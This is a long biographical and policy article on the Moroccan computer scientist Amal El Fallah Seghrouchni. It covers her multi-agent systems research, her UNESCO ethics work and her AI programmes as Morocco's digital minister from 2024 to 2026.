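# Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni: AI researcher, UNESCO ethics adviser and Morocco's digital minister from 2024 to 2026

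## From multi-agent research in Paris to Morocco's AI centre and the ministry

Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni is a Moroccan computer scientist who worked in Paris for most of her career. Before joining the government, she was a professor at Sorbonne University and executive president of AI Movement, the International Center for Artificial Intelligence of Morocco, which belongs to Mohammed VI Polytechnic University (UM6P). She also sat on COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology. From 23 October 2024 until a new government took office in October 2026, she was a minister delegate under Morocco's Head of Government, responsible for digital transition and administrative reform.

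She earned her doctorate in computer science at Pierre and Marie Curie University (Paris 6) in 1991, according to WomenTech's profile, *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*. In 2000 she received the habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral research, from Paris 13 University.

### Agents, plans and languages

Her field is multi-agent systems, in which software or robotic agents each decide for themselves but must coordinate to reach their goals. Suppose four drones have to watch twelve buildings without central control. Each starts with three buildings. A drone offers the others any building that is too far out of its way. Each of them replies with the extra distance it would have to fly, and the lowest bidder takes the building. A drone that must land to recharge first auctions off all three of its buildings, and the rest carry on. Coordination is hard because every drone acts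 on partial and sometimes stale information, so choices that look sensible individually can leave a building unwatched. El Fallah Seghrouchni worked on this task. The publication list of LIP6, the Paris computer science laboratory where she did her research, includes a 2012 paper with Cyril Poulet and Vincent Corruble on auctions for patrols in open systems, where agents can come and go, and further papers on patrolling up to 2023.

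Much of her early work concerned planning. When agents plan separately, their plans can conflict, for example because two robots need the same tool or one undoes what the other has done. In 1996 she and Serge Haddad proposed writing such plans as recursive Petri nets. An ordinary Petri net is a diagram in which tokens sit in places and move whenever an event (a "transition") fires, which makes it easy to see which actions can run in parallel and which have to wait. In the recursive version, a transition can start a new net with its own tokens, and the parent net receives the result only once the new net has finished. "Deliver the parts" can therefore be a single step in an agent's plan that expands into a full sub-plan when the agent carries it out. Agents can refine, abstract or merge their plans at the level of detail they need.

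The model did not handle time explicitly, a gap she later tried to fill using automata with several clocks. Theorists nonetheless continued to study it. Haddad and Poitrenaud (2007), in *Recursive Petri nets*, proved that it can express patterns of starting and stopping processes that ordinary Petri nets cannot. Haddad and Khmelnitsky (2020) extended it further in *Dynamic Recursive Petri Nets*.

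Her best-known system is CLAIM, a programming language she built with her doctoral student Alexandru Suna for writing agents that can both reason and move around a network. Around 2000, languages such as AgentSpeak and 3APL let programmers write agents that hold knowledge and pursue goals, but those agents stayed on one machine. The ambient calculus, a mathematical notation for programs that move around a network, could not represent reasoning. *CLAIM and SyMPA*, the pair's chapter in a 2005 book on multi-agent programming, describes the language and SyMPA, the Java platform that runs it.

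A CLAIM agent has a parent, possibly sub-agents, a store of knowledge, a list of goals, a queue of messages and a set of capabilities. Each capability consists of a message that triggers it, a condition, a process to run and the effects that follow. The agent can work forwards by taking a message from the queue, finding the capabilities it triggers, checking their conditions and running them. It can also work backwards from a goal to the capabilities that would achieve it. If one of these depends on an effect that only another agent can produce, it sends that agent a request. Agents move by entering a neighbour, leaving their parent or migrating to another computer. For migration, SyMPA saves the agent's state, encrypts it, sends it to the other computer and resumes the agent's CLAIM processes where they stopped.

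El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna illustrate this with a small strategy game. A Creator agent in a village makes a Seeker and gives it the names of the known resource sites, which are on different computers. The Seeker migrates to a site, counts the wood, stone and food there, and sends a request for help to the village. The Creator then sends a Woodcutter, a Miner and a Hunter, using up resources to make new ones if none is available. They collect what they can, return and wait for the next call. The Creator coordinates the other agents, so the game is less decentralised than the drone patrol, but the Creator has no information about what a site holds until a Seeker reports.

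The chapter also gives formal rules for many of the steps a program can take, though not for the Java methods and web services it calls. These rules were groundwork for proving that a program does what its designer intended. Moving agents are awkward because the rules allow the same program to end in different states, depending on which agent moves first. Suppose one agent is about to enter a second, which is about to leave their common parent. If the first moves first, it travels along inside the second. If the second moves first, the two are no longer neighbours and the first cannot enter. Proofs of correctness were still in progress in 2005, and the platform was a prototype that had run up to 30 agents on one computer and applications spread over at most ten computers. The applications included electronic markets, a network of digital libraries and a model of the coffee trade in Veracruz,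 Mexico.

The first CLAIM paper won a best paper award at the French-language conference on multi-agent systems in 2003, according to her Sorbonne profile, SCAI's *Amal EL FALLAH SEGHROUCHNI*. Bordini, Braubach and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Programming Languages and Platforms for Multi-Agent Systems*, praised the language's expressiveness and the platform's robustness, but she was one of the survey's nine authors. They conceded that hardly anyone had yet tried the field's languages in large industrial applications, and that programmers lacked proper debugging tools. The bluntest criticism came from Benea (2012), a member of her own group, whose conference slides for *S-CLAIM* said that CLAIM had a complex syntax that was hard to follow, used a lot of computing resources and could not run on mixed networks of devices. To address these problems, El Fallah Seghrouchni, Benea and eight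 others published *S-CLAIM* that year, a lighter language for mobile devices and "smart rooms", and tried it out in a demonstration.

Another weakness of most such languages is that their agents respond to a goal by picking a ready-made plan and starting on it at once. *Temporal Planning in Dynamic Environments for CLAIM Agents*, a doctoral thesis she directed, added planning over time to CLAIM. According to its summary, acting without planning ahead can put the goal out of reach. She also worked with Caroline Chopinaud and Patrick Taillibert on agents that monitor their own behaviour while running. LIP6 lists their 2006 conference paper on preventing harmful behaviour in autonomous agents, written well before that became a popular subject.

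By 2021 machine learning could train agents, which raised the question of whether people would still program them by hand. In *Agent Programming in the Cognitive Era*, Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues (2021) argued for adding learning to programmed agents, which they consider easier to understand and verify than learned ones. They start from the belief-desire-intention model, in which a programmer specifies what an agent believes, what it wants and which plans it may commit to. The agent can call learned components as outside services, for instance to recognise speech, or the developer can build them into the agent's decision cycle, where they might learn which plan suits which situation. For tasks with safety or regulatory rules, the developer fixes the critical steps and lets the agent learn the others, an approach they call "bounded adaptation". The paper sets out a research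 agenda and reports no experiments. It leaves open where to draw the line between fixed and learned behaviour and how to certify the result.

From 2003 she also co-organised ProMAS, a workshop series on programming multi-agent systems, and co-edited its reference books, including *Multi-Agent Programming* (2009) with Dix and colleagues. She was general chair of the 2020 edition of AAMAS, the field's main international conference.

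### The team at LIP6

LIP6 is a joint laboratory of Sorbonne University and the French research agency CNRS. El Fallah Seghrouchni created its multi-agent systems team in 2006 and led it until 2021, according to her e-Governance Conference speaker biography. She also co-led the laboratory's wider research axis on AI and data science, which had more than 120 permanent staff.

The team was small. LIP6's *Document d'autoévaluation*, which the laboratory wrote for France's research evaluation agency, lists ten permanent members in 2017 and eight in 2022, while doctoral students rose from six to ten. The team worked on coordination between agents, simulation of human societies, agent languages and architectures, and the generation of creative content, chiefly music. One long-running project, WorkSim, simulated the French labour market agent by agent to help evaluate public policy. The team collaborated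 with Ubisoft, Toyota, the French public employment service and the defence and electronics group Thales. El Fallah Seghrouchni's own closest industrial tie was with Thales, where she was an external collaborator of the airborne systems division from 2009 to 2015. Some of her students wrote theses on related subjects, such as replanning for a fleet of drones and scheduling the sensors on an aircraft.

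Nicolas Maudet took over the team on 21 October 2021, after she went on part-time secondment to found AI Movement. According to LIP6, her departure, together with others, left the team much less able to supervise students.

Sources give different totals for her output. Faouzi (2024), in *Morocco's AI Trailblazer*, an article from the day she joined the government, credits her with 35 doctoral students, 24 books and more than 200 papers. The bibliographic page *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni* on CSAuthors, which draws on a publication database, lists at least 182 papers between 1993 and 2026. A few appeared while she was minister, including one from July 2025 on defending large language models against attackers who tamper with the scores a model uses to choose its next word.

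### AI Movement

UM6P created AI Movement in March 2021, according to the state news agency MAP. Its purpose, according to UM6P's *The Moroccan International Center for Artificial Intelligence*, is to build Moroccan expertise in AI and data science and make the country a regional hub. As the centre's head, El Fallah Seghrouchni listed field and strategic studies, training, research, and the transfer of results to industry and society in *The Executive President's Message*. She also wrote that ethical and responsible AI "is a democratic issue today".

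The money comes from OCP, Morocco's state-controlled phosphate and fertiliser company. *OCP SA*, a project description by MIGA, the World Bank Group's investment guarantee agency, states that OCP fully owns UM6P through its foundation. MIGA guaranteed a ten-year loan for a new UM6P campus near Rabat, whose planned occupants included the AI centre. Barlaman Today's *Morocco seeks to lead in AI but will need to allocate more resources to reach its goal* (2024), a summary of an article in *Le Monde*, names the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as the centre's co-founder alongside OCP, whereas MAP mentions only UM6P. The summary also describes the centre as OCP's main investment in AI, at a time when Morocco had been slow to adopt its own AI plan.

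In July 2022 the centre signed a partnership with UNESCO for joint training projects in Africa, according to Morocco World News. Its building in Rabat, the "Ai Dome", opened that November. At the inauguration UM6P gave prizes to students from a hackathon on AI for women's empowerment, which AI Movement had run with UN Women Morocco, ActuIA reported. In March 2023 the centre helped Morocco's delegation stage a conference on AI and African development at UNESCO's headquarters.

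On 14 November 2023, UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, approved AI Movement as Africa's first Category 2 centre for AI. Such centres work under UNESCO's auspices but are not legally part of it, as UM6P (2023) explained the next day in *Le Centre international d'intelligence artificielle du Maroc « Ai Movement »*. AI Movement remained part of the university. UNESCO, the Moroccan government and AI Movement formalised the status in a three-way agreement signed at a forum in Rabat held from 3 to 5 June 2024, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Africa Adopts Consensus on Artificial Intelligence for the Continent*.

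El Fallah Seghrouchni presented the forum's closing text, the "African Consensus", and the participants approved it by acclamation, according to a release carried by Publicnow (2024). The text is a non-binding call to action, and its recommendations included infrastructure, datasets in African languages and measures against brain drain. According to another release on Publicnow (2024), UNESCO and AI Movement would aim to train 5,000 African civil servants in AI and digital transformation over the following three years. She left the executive presidency within four months of this announcement. As far as these accounts show, the centre had by then delivered a building, a student competition, several conferences and a set of agreements, while the regional hub and the large training programme were still plans.

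### The appointment of October 2024

On 23 October 2024 King Mohammed VI received a reshuffled government at the Royal Palace in Rabat, and El Fallah Seghrouchni replaced Ghita Mezzour as minister for digital transition and administrative reform. The Authenticity and Modernity Party (PAM), a member of the governing coalition, had proposed her, according to El Fassi's *Who is Amal Fellah Seghrouchni*. She came from academia rather than party politics. At the time she also held a Thales-endowed chair in AI for radars that adapt to what they detect, at Sorbonne University Abu Dhabi. She kept a link with AI Movement as its honorary president, according to UN Global Compact's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*.

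A minister delegate holds a portfolio under another member of the government, in her case the Head of Government, Aziz Akhannouch. Morocco's 2011 constitution gives the power to issue regulations to the Head of Government, who may delegate part of it to ministers. She could run her department and draft bills and decrees, but bills had to pass the Government Council, which Akhannouch chaired, before they reached parliament, and decrees of general application needed his signature. She also inherited the Digital Morocco 2030 strategy, which the government had announced shortly before she arrived. Much of what was to be digitised under it, from hospitals to courts and tax offices, was the responsibility of other ministers, over whom she had no authority of her own.

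## Her views on AI ethics and her work in UNESCO and UN bodies

El Fallah Seghrouchni advised UNESCO on the ethics of technology for more than four years before she joined the government. Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's Director-General at the time, appointed her to COMEST in early 2020.

### COMEST

COMEST has eighteen appointed members from science, law, philosophy and other fields, according to SCAI's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni appointed to UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics* (2020). UNESCO's Director-General appoints them as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Eleven more members represent UNESCO's science programmes and international scientific bodies ex officio. The commission formulates ethical principles that give decision-makers more than economic criteria, on subjects from climate change and water to nanotechnology and information technology. Its advice is not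 binding on states.

Hatim (2020), in *Morocco's Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni Joins UNESCO Ethics Commission*, reported that her term on the commission would run for four years, from 2020 to 2023. UNESCO later renewed it, and its membership list of August 2024, *Composition of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), gives her dates as 2020 to 2027. She became a minister two months after that list appeared. Members serve in a personal capacity, which fits poorly with holding government office, and it is unclear whether she kept her seat.

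Her own share of the commission's work is hard to trace. In a June interview, Sofrecom's *Ethics* (2021), she said COMEST was working on the ethics of land use and of connected objects, everyday devices that collect data and send it over the internet. She did not describe her own role in either subject. The commission's preliminary study on the ethics of AI dates from 2019, before she joined.

She should not get credit for drafting the UNESCO Recommendation either. In March 2020, within weeks of El Fallah Seghrouchni's appointment, Azoulay picked a separate group of 24 experts to draft it. One of them, Fatima Roumate of Mohammed V University in Rabat, is also Moroccan, so the two appointments are easy to confuse. The North Africa Post's *Moroccan Fatima Roumate Joins UNESCO Artificial Intelligence Experts Group* also covered Roumate's selection.

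### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021, and its 193 member states agreed to apply it "on a voluntary basis" (UNESCO, 2021). Each state decides which laws or other measures it needs. The drafters avoided a single definition of AI because any definition would have to change with the technology. The Recommendation covers systems that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, at every stage from research to disposal.

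The text starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles express these values in a form closer to instructions. *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2023), a set of lecture slides by a South African member of COMEST, covers all ten.

| Principle | What states and developers should do |
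|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | Use AI only as far as a legitimate aim requires |
| Safety and security | Prevent unwanted harm and close weaknesses to attack |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Share the benefits, limit bias and offer a remedy for discrimination |
| Sustainability | Keep assessing social, economic and environmental effects |
| Privacy and data protection | Protect personal data throughout a system's life |
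| Human oversight and determination | Keep a person or legal entity answerable and, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to humans |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclose and explain as much as the context calls for |
| Responsibility and accountability | Trace decisions based on AI back to the people and organisations responsible |
| Awareness and literacy | Teach the public about AI and the value of data |
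| Adaptive governance and collaboration | Respect national sovereignty over data and involve marginalised groups |

These principles can conflict. For example, fully explaining why a system refused someone a loan might reveal other customers' data. The Recommendation calls for such conflicts to be assessed in context, guided by proportionality and human rights. That flexibility probably helped 193 governments to agree, but it leaves each of them to resolve the hardest conflicts itself.

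### Morocco's readiness assessment

In March 2022, four months after the Recommendation was adopted, Morocco announced that it would put it into practice. At that point Morocco had only committed to doing so, although Latrech (2022), in *Morocco, UNESCO Pledge to Strengthen Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, reported that the country "has implemented" it. Ghita Mezzour, then the digital minister, promised a national commission to draw up a roadmap, and a steering committee held its first meeting that November. In 2023 Morocco became one of four pilot countries for UNESCO's assessment of how ready a state is to govern and use AI.

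The tool for this is UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023). It combines statistics with qualitative questions under five headings: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and infrastructure. In Morocco, 23 ministries and agencies took part, and more than 300 people attended consultations. UNESCO published the results in 2024 as *Rapport d'évaluation de l'état de préparation à l'intelligence artificielle*.

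The assessors found a reasonable base. Morocco had laws on electronic transactions, consumer protection, personal data and cybercrime, and ranked 35th of 195 countries for open data. Its researchers published 1,123 papers on AI in 2022, up from 89 ten years earlier. Women made up 42.2% of engineering graduates in 2018, one of the highest shares in the world. The assessors also listed AI Movement, which has UNESCO status, among the country's strengths.

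The gaps were mostly in the rules that apply when something goes wrong. Morocco had no law on AI, no liability rules to settle who is responsible for damage an AI system causes and how it is repaired, and no specific rules for public bodies that buy AI systems. Its data protection law dated from 2009 and needed updating. The country also lacked a national AI strategy, a policy on AI's environmental effects and a policy for using AI to preserve local languages and heritage. Research spending was at most 0.75% of GDP, and courses on ethics were scarce. UNESCO made 17 recommendations, including a governance body with members from several sectors, revised laws and retraining for workers whose jobs AI changes.

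Mezzour's ministry carried out the exercise with UNESCO, and El Fallah Seghrouchni is not among the experts the assessors thank by name. She inherited the findings when she replaced Mezzour.

At the launch in Rabat, UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos praised Morocco's infrastructure, open data and training, according to The North Africa Post's *UNESCO presents Morocco's AI Readiness Assessment Report*. UNESCO had produced the assessment with the ministry, so her praise was not independent. Many of the good marks also come from international rankings or the existence of a law, which are weak evidence of how officials treat people in practice. In *Machine Intelligence in Africa*, a survey of more than 400 articles, Tapo, Traoré and colleagues (2024) object to ranking African countries by a single index because it leaves out what governments do beyond their speeches. Morocco ranked 88th of 193 on the AI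 readiness index that the assessors used, behind Egypt and Tunisia. The assessment method also does not test any AI system in use, which the Recommendation leaves to a separate ethical impact assessment.

### Her stated positions

El Fallah Seghrouchni gave her fullest list of safeguards in the 2021 Sofrecom interview. She argued that AI worries people more than other new sciences do because it touches "their most intimate aspects". It can recognise faces, hold conversations, provoke emotions and nudge people into decisions they wrongly believe they made freely. She said developers should adapt a technology to what its users can understand, since otherwise their consent is neither free nor informed. Users should be able to withdraw consent and have their data corrected or erased. Organisations should collect only the data they need and respect legal time limits on its use. She also wanted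 a public debate on what is at stake, and protection from discrimination for people without access to digital tools.

She called for eradicating every kind of bias, which goes further than the UNESCO Recommendation's call for "all reasonable efforts" to minimise it. Eradication is probably impossible, because fairness has several definitions and a system can meet one while failing another. For example, a bank's lending model may reject men and women at the same rate but turn down more women than men who would have repaid. She acknowledged a tension between efficiency and ethics, but said faster innovation did not excuse ignoring the risks.

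In IDM's *Interview with Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*, given in 2024 about two months before she became minister, she named cognitive manipulation and harm to human dignity as the main ethical dangers. She also made the commercial argument that Morocco had to meet international standards so that it could export its products. This gives companies a reason to comply whatever their ethical views, but only with standards that foreign buyers or regulators enforce.

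In the same interview, she said the main obstacle to AI in Morocco was a shortage of trained people, especially senior specialists who could guide younger ones. AI Movement was teaching children from the age of eight as well as master's and doctoral students. As an example of inclusion, she cited the centre's Tarjwomen tool, which helps rural women who cannot read to understand documents. She did not say how many women used it or how often it made mistakes. The error rate matters because these users cannot check the original.

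In December 2024, as a minister, she took part in a session on transparency at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh. According to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI development highlighted at IGF 2024* (2024), she distinguished transparency from explainability, which the Recommendation puts under one principle. She said transparency concerns how a system meets expectations, while explainability is more technical and concerns justifying the system's decisions. In the loan example, a transparent bank would tell customers that it uses a model and what the model is for. If the model were also explainable, the bank could give an applicant the reasons for a refusal. The distinction is useful because a bank can easily disclose that it uses a model without being able to explain the model's decisions. She also described Morocco's work on linguistic diversity, a practical problem in a country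 where people speak Moroccan Arabic and several Amazigh languages.

In a later speech to public administrators, she listed digital sovereignty, cybersecurity and data governance as conditions for responsible AI, along with transparency and action against algorithmic bias, according to MCG24's *Artificial Intelligence*. Sovereignty had not been on her list in 2021. Her emphasis had moved from what users can refuse to what the state can control, but her job had also changed, and two lists are not much evidence that she had changed her mind.

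She has written little on ethics compared with her technical work. She states her ethical positions mainly in interviews and speeches, in a sentence or two, and seldom responds to opposing views. Her 2006 paper on preventing harmful behaviour in autonomous agents comes closest to combining ethics with her technical work.

### Building AI as an ethical demand

Several of these positions point to the argument that a country that wants AI to respect its people has to build some of it, not only buy it. Others have made the case in more detail. In UN Geneva's *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa* (2024), Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese member of the UN's advisory body on AI, warned of a new colonisation if foreign companies keep using African data without involving local people. At a Carnegie Council panel (2021), the South African technologist Warren Hero said that disease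 databases draw heavily on European populations, so software that relies on them can serve African patients badly. Tapo and colleagues argue that most current language tools make little use of the large collections of African speech, which shuts out people who cannot read or write.

Another reason is legal. Nanjira Sambuli, a Kenyan policy researcher on the same panel, asked how a US company can be accountable to the citizens of a country where it is not registered. Moroccan courts at least have jurisdiction over a Moroccan developer.

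But a locally owned system can still be unfair. Suppose a Moroccan company builds software that ranks households for welfare payments, using Moroccan data on Moroccan servers. If most of the data comes from towns, the software may underrate need in villages. A family that loses its payment has to be able to find out why, appeal, and claim compensation, and using a Moroccan developer does not guarantee any of these. According to UNESCO's assessors, Morocco had no AI liability or procurement rules in 2024, so the family would have lacked the protection of such rules whoever built the software. Domestic ownership can even weaken oversight if the government has paid for a system it should regulate and wants it to succeed.

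Sambuli proposed starting earlier, with audits before a government deploys a system and a say for the communities it will serve, who know their own circumstances even if they are not technical experts. She also warned that new technology is introduced where older failures of governance persist, and that a system tried out in Rwanda will not necessarily work in Burkina Faso. Tapo and colleagues add that African projects can also overlook local people. They describe AI strategies that came from outside the continent, and meetings that had no practical effect, held in hotels where local people could not afford a night.

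A narrower argument for building AI still holds. Hero pointed out that finding bias in an algorithm takes deep technical knowledge, and people who can build a system are better placed to inspect one that their government wants to buy. That supports El Fallah Seghrouchni's emphasis on training more than national ownership. Her 2021 safeguards also address much of the objection, since rights to information, consent and erasure apply to any developer. However, enforcing those rights requires a law and a regulator, which a domestic industry does not provide.

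### Other international roles

El Fallah Seghrouchni was also a member of the expert group for UNESCO's project on AI and the Futures of Learning, according to her profile by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. The king appointed her to Morocco's High Council of Education, Training and Scientific Research for 2022 to 2027.

The same profile describes her as a commissioner of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023. She is not on HCSS's map of the commission's members, *GC REAIM World Map*, or among the commissioners and experts listed in the commission's final report, *Responsible by Design* (2025). It is unclear when or why she left. The chair and commissioners named in the report are responsible for it, so its conclusions are not evidence of her views.

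The commissioners published it on 24 September 2025, according to UNODA's *Responsible by Design* (2025). Their central idea is that armed forces and companies should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development, rather than review it at the end. They made five core recommendations:

- Base military AI on international law and ethical principles, with detailed guidance on which uses are unlawful.
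- Agree, in legally binding form, that humans keep the decision to authorise nuclear weapons.
- Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, backed by training and rigorous testing.
- Set up a permanent international dialogue that includes states, industry and civil society.
- Create a central network of experts to help states that lack the knowledge.

The outcome document of a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, reflected the first and third recommendations but left out the other three, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Of the 85 states that attended, 40 had endorsed the document, which is not legally binding, by late February. The United States and China were not among them.

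As a minister she represented Morocco at UN meetings on AI and digital policy. According to Digital Watch's *IGF 2024 Opening Ceremony* (2024), she spoke at the opening of the Riyadh forum in December 2024 about how digital technology is changing government services, and cited the Manhattan Declaration, which calls for an inclusive global scientific understanding of AI. In July 2026, three months before she left office, she attended the opening in Geneva of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Gouvernance de l'IA* (2026) and Le Matin's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni prend part au Dialogue mondial sur la gouvernance* (2026) both covered the two-day meeting.

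## Morocco's AI programmes under her: strategy, institutions, training and money

Akhannouch's government launched Morocco's national digital strategy, Digital Morocco 2030, on 25 September 2024, after two years of preparation. Ghita Mezzour was digital minister at the time. El Fallah Seghrouchni took over the ministry four weeks later, kept the strategy and built an AI programme on it.

### The strategy she inherited

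Digital Morocco 2030 aims to put public services online and to build a digital economy that makes Moroccan products and creates jobs. Both aims rely on better digital skills, cloud services and network coverage. The government's slides, *Digital Morocco 2030* (2024), contain targets for 2026 and 2030.

| Target | Starting point | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World rank in the UN's index of online public services | 100th (2024) | 85th | 50th |
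| Startups | About 380 (2022) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Money raised by startups, in dirhams | 260 million (2022) | 2 billion | 7 billion |
| Revenue from outsourcing and digital exports, in dirhams | 17.9 billion (2023) | 25 billion | 40 billion |
| Jobs in outsourcing and digital exports | 140,000 (2023) | 190,000 | 270,000 |
| Households that can get fibre | 1.5 million (2022) | 4.4 million | 5.6 million |
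| Share of the population with 5G coverage | None (2022) | 25% | 70% |

The government also wanted to create 240,000 digital jobs and train 100,000 young people a year in digital skills, up from 14,000 in 2022. It committed 11 billion dirhams for 2024 to 2026, MAP reported. Telecom operators were investing $8 billion, about seven times the government's commitment, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Morocco to Accelerate Its Digital Strategy* (2025).

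Two of the slides covered AI, and neither included a figure. The government planned to organise its data, train officials to use it, try out AI in public services, support AI startups and attract foreign AI companies. The AI directorate, the Jazari Institutes, the regional hub and the AI roadmap came later, under El Fallah Seghrouchni. Mezzour's ministry had already set the cloud policy, under which Moroccan operators would run a "sovereign" cloud for public bodies and vital infrastructure, while the big international providers would set up in Morocco to serve other businesses.

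Digital training was also expanding before she became minister. Public universities had nearly doubled their enrolment in digital subjects in a year, from 10,712 to 21,125, according to *Digital Talents* (2024), a government brochure from the month before she took office. The authorities had accredited 183 new digital courses, and a job-training programme called JobInTech had taught its first 1,000 people.

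### From parliament to a national roadmap

El Fallah Seghrouchni presented her additions to parliament in May 2025. *Morocco Anchors ‘Digital 2030’ Strategy in AI* (Kassouwi, 2025) lists them as an AI directorate, a regional hub with the UN Development Programme (UNDP), a network of AI institutes in all twelve regions, two training programmes for young people and a national conference. Kassouwi noted that many of Morocco's AI initiatives were still only projects.

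Morocco's first national conference on AI opened in Salé, next to Rabat, on 1 July 2025. In her opening speech, El Fallah Seghrouchni said the state should treat AI as a core institutional responsibility and not merely a technical tool, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Morocco’s Deputy Minister Stresses AI Integration as Key to National Sovereignty*. She wanted to realign Digital Morocco 2030 towards full use of AI, and said the technology could either deepen inequality or reduce it.

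Six months later, on 12 January 2026, her ministry launched a national AI roadmap, "Maroc IA 2030", at an event in Rabat called "AI Made in Morocco". AI Made in Morocco is also the name of the whole effort to build AI products and companies in the country, and the roadmap is the plan for that effort. The roadmap drew on the conference's conclusions, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Morocco Launches ‘Maroc IA 2030’ Roadmap To Strengthen AI Governance, Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The effort and the roadmap share the same 2030 targets of 100 billion dirhams for the economy, 50,000 jobs and 200,000 people trained in AI.

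The ministry groups the roadmap's ten programmes under three headings: sovereignty and trust, innovation and competitiveness, and adoption and influence. Rules come first, in 2025 and 2026. Certification and a trust label for AI systems follow from 2027, and alignment with international frameworks in 2029 and 2030, according to Industries.ma's *How Morocco wants to regulate and accelerate the transformation by 2030*.

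Some of the programmes are shared tools for the administration. In *Morocco AI 2030*, Benzine (2026) described a national "Data Factory" that would collect public data, anonymise it and prepare it for training AI models. A "Software Factory" would store code that public bodies can reuse. For example, if the tax office has already paid for a program that checks a citizen's identity, a hospital could adapt it instead of buying its own.

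On 8 September 2026, five weeks before the king appointed a new government, the ministry announced that implementation of the roadmap had begun. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Morocco is officially entering its AI era* reports that the ministry presented Idarati AI, an assistant that helps people understand and complete administrative procedures, and a marketplace for AI products that run on infrastructure under Moroccan control.

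The state's 11 billion dirhams covered AI as well as fibre networks, but only until the end of 2026, four years before the roadmap's targets are due. Outside funding started in her last months in office, when the World Bank announced a programme in June 2026 to support a digital wallet, cloud services for public bodies, AI centres of excellence and startups. The World Bank's *Two new programs to advance Morocco's digital transformation and climate resilience* (2026) forecasts that the programme will attract close to $200 million of private capital, because the government will share investors' risk. *Morocco has 2.5 billion DH plan for AI startups* (El Khyat, 2026) reports that in November, after she left office, the government outlined a financing mechanism meant to raise 2.5 billion dirhams under AI Made in Morocco.

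### The AI directorate and the Jazari Institutes

The General Directorate for Artificial Intelligence was to coordinate AI projects across the state and oversee partnerships with companies, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Morocco Fast-Tracks National AI Strategy*. It was a sensible response to her lack of authority over other ministers, but as part of her ministry, it would have had no more power over them than she did. It is unclear whether the directorate opened before she left.

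The Jazari Institutes made more progress. They are centres of excellence that link university research to local industry and public services, and at least one is planned for each region. A national institute, Jazari Root, leads the network, finds money and partners for it, and builds tools the others can reuse. Each regional institute is a joint project of universities, local authorities and companies, and uses existing laboratories.

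El Fallah Seghrouchni launched Jazari Root at the January 2026 event. By September the ministry counted four institutes in the network's first group, Benzine reported:

- Jazari Root works on language technology for Arabic, French, Moroccan Arabic and Amazigh, on document processing and privacy tools, and on testing how AI systems perform in Moroccan conditions.
- Jazari Smart City covers urban data, planning and housing, including "digital twins", computer models of a place on which planners can try out changes.
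- Jazari EduTech covers education.
- Jazari Industrie X.0 brings computer vision, robotics and automation into factories.

To set up the industry institute, for example, the ministries of industry, finance and digital transition signed a founding agreement at a seminar in Fez with several universities, among them Sidi Mohamed Ben Abdellah, Moulay Ismail and Al Akhawayn, according to iAfrica. The finance ministry's involvement matters because an institute needs a budget every year. However, a founding agreement does not create laboratories or staff, and the ministry's announcements do not make clear how many of either the four institutes had by October 2026.

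### Training for the young

The two youth programmes would teach digital and AI skills to 8- to 18-year-olds. AI Movement already taught children, so El Fallah Seghrouchni was expanding a small scheme nationwide. This is much harder because it depends on teachers in thousands of schools who answer to the education minister. Both programmes were in preparation in May 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry still listed introducing children to AI among its goals for 2030. It is unclear who would run and pay for the programmes.

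The target of 200,000 people trained in AI overlaps with what Digital Morocco 2030 already promised. If the country trains 100,000 people a year in digital skills by 2030, it could reach the AI target by adding AI to courses that many of them would take anyway. That might be good policy, but it would not produce 200,000 extra specialists. Certificates also cannot quickly fix the shortage of senior specialists that she described in 2024.

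### The regional hub with UNDP

El Fallah Seghrouchni's ministry and UNDP signed an agreement during the July 2025 conference to help Arab and African countries improve digital public services, use AI responsibly and build the institutions and rules this requires (UNDP, 2025). The work would run through a Digital for Sustainable Development (D4SD) hub, where countries develop and test services together. UNDP listed health, education, climate resilience and governance as the main subjects.

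The partners launched the hub in New York in September 2025. The hub gave Morocco a regional role that fitted El Fallah Seghrouchni's wider diplomacy. In Fez, she called the country a possible "third voice" on AI governance, separate from the American, European and Chinese approaches. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which normally records intentions without binding either side to spend money, and UNDP's announcement did not mention a budget.

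### AI in planning and administration

On 3 February 2026 El Fallah Seghrouchni told the Web Summit in Doha that Morocco was using AI to support economic planning, run its administration and deliver public services. Moho Amer (2026), in *Web Summit Qatar*, reported no example of a planning tool, so it is hard to judge how far Morocco had gone in using AI for planning. The minister put more emphasis on making public databases work together, which has to happen before any model can draw on them. She also called for large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that suit regional languages and that African and Arab countries could each run themselves.

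She had been more specific in a 2025 interview, African Business' *Morocco prepares for future with five-year digital plan*, saying that Morocco had 30 million birth certificates on paper, most of them badly written, and was using machine learning to read them with about 88% accuracy. If that means 88% of certificates were read correctly, 3.6 million would still need correcting. If it means 88% of words, a certificate with 30 words would contain three or four mistakes on average. Either way, someone has to find the errors, because a wrong name or date of birth can end up in a person's school records, passport and inheritance claims.

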